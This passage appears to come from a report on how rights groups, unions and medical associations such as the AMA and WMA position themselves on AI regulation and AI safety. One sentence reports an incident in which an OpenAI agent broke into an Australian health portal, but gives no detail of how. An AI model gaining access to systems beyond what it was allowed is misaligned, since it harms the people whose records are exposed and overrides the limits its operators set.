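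The signatories had two main complaints. They thought the summit concentrated on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms, or living under biometric surveillance. They also objected that the government had invited the companies but left out most of the workers and communities AI affected.

The first complaint resembles the bioethicists' criticism of extinction talk, and a health argument could partly answer it, because the harm spectrum includes unemployment and discrimination. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley mentioned bias and privacy, although most of it was about frontier AI. The second complaint is harder to answer, because a longer list of harms will not satisfy someone who objects to who is making the decisions, particularly if doctors and executives write the list.

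Rights groups and AI safety groups can also want opposite things from the same policy. *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a petition by the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, warns that medical AI could reinforce discrimination and help the authorities track immigrants and women seeking abortions. Safety researchers often want companies to monitor conversations for signs that a user is suicidal or trying to build a weapon. But a woman in a state that bans abortion may be in more danger from a company reading her questions about pregnancy than from the chatbot's answers.

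Some health organisations therefore prefer digital rights groups as partners. Medact belongs to IPPNW and shares its concerns about nuclear weapons, but its best-known work on technology in Britain is a campaign against Palantir, an American data company, over its role in handling National Health Service records. Medact's objections are about privacy, trust and Palantir's military work.

The gap had narrowed by 2026, mainly without help from doctors. In March a broad group of organisations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which demands, among other things, that companies test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs. Its supporters included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation that had signed the letter against the Bletchley summit. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful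 systems, also supported it.

Churches, teachers and bereaved parents are also prominent among the declaration's supporters, but none of the first two dozen organisations on its list is a medical association. It is evidence that an idea from medicine can help unite groups that used to disagree.

### Medical associations

The largest doctors' organisations have detailed AI policies, nearly all about patient care. The title of the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* limits its scope to medical care. The American Medical Association (AMA) also prefers "augmented intelligence", a term that presents AI as an aid to doctors rather than a replacement for them.

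The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a fairly cautious approach to regulation within medicine. Under its standing policy, oversight of health care AI should depend on the AI's likely harms and benefits, including its expected uses, how much it does without human involvement, and the evidence that it is safe, effective and fair. *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* applies the same approach to generative AI and asks the FDA to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Neither position would affect a frontier model that was not used as a medical product.

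Events in September 2026 show that these organisations worry most about claims that AI is better informed than doctors. On 29 September Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, told a summit that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". An OpenAI manager told the same summit that failing to get a second opinion from AI was already malpractice. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA and five other organisations replied the next day that such claims diminish doctors' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists the other signatories, which represent family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and surgeons.

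The six organisations wrote that "we need to move carefully", but they were writing about clinical practice. The passages that Littrell quotes cover the standing of doctors and how hospitals should use AI. The organisations wrote this within a week of the news that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health portal, the incident that Armitage's group used to recruit doctors.

Medical groups have good reasons to concentrate on AI in clinical practice, given their members' concerns. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians published in 2026, 81% used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023, and 85% wanted a say in how their practice adopted it. Legal liability was among their chief concerns. If a doctor follows an AI's unusual advice and the patient dies, a court may find that the doctor departed from the standard of care. If the doctor ignores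 the advice, someone may soon call that malpractice too. A doctor can face this problem several times a week, while the risk of human extinction from AI does not change how the doctor treats patients.

Doctors also have an interest in the outcome. A paper in *JAMA* that September, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla, concluded that AI alone would probably do better than doctors, with or without AI, at the thinking parts of medicine. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies behind it were simulations. That is a fair criticism, but the AMA would have had reason to resist the conclusion even if the evidence had been perfect. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes supporting health care from practising medicine, which protects doctors' jobs as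 well as their patients.

Neither association limits itself to dangers in the clinic. The World Medical Association lists climate change and chemicals among its public health subjects, and it has condemned nuclear weapons since the 1990s. Doctors can already measure the illnesses that heat and pollution cause, so taking a position on climate change or chemicals required less trust in forecasts than taking one on AGI would. The AMA's delegates vote on its policies, and its state societies and specialist sections can propose resolutions. A few American members of Physicians for AI Safety could therefore ask the AMA to take a position on frontier AI without first persuading its leaders.
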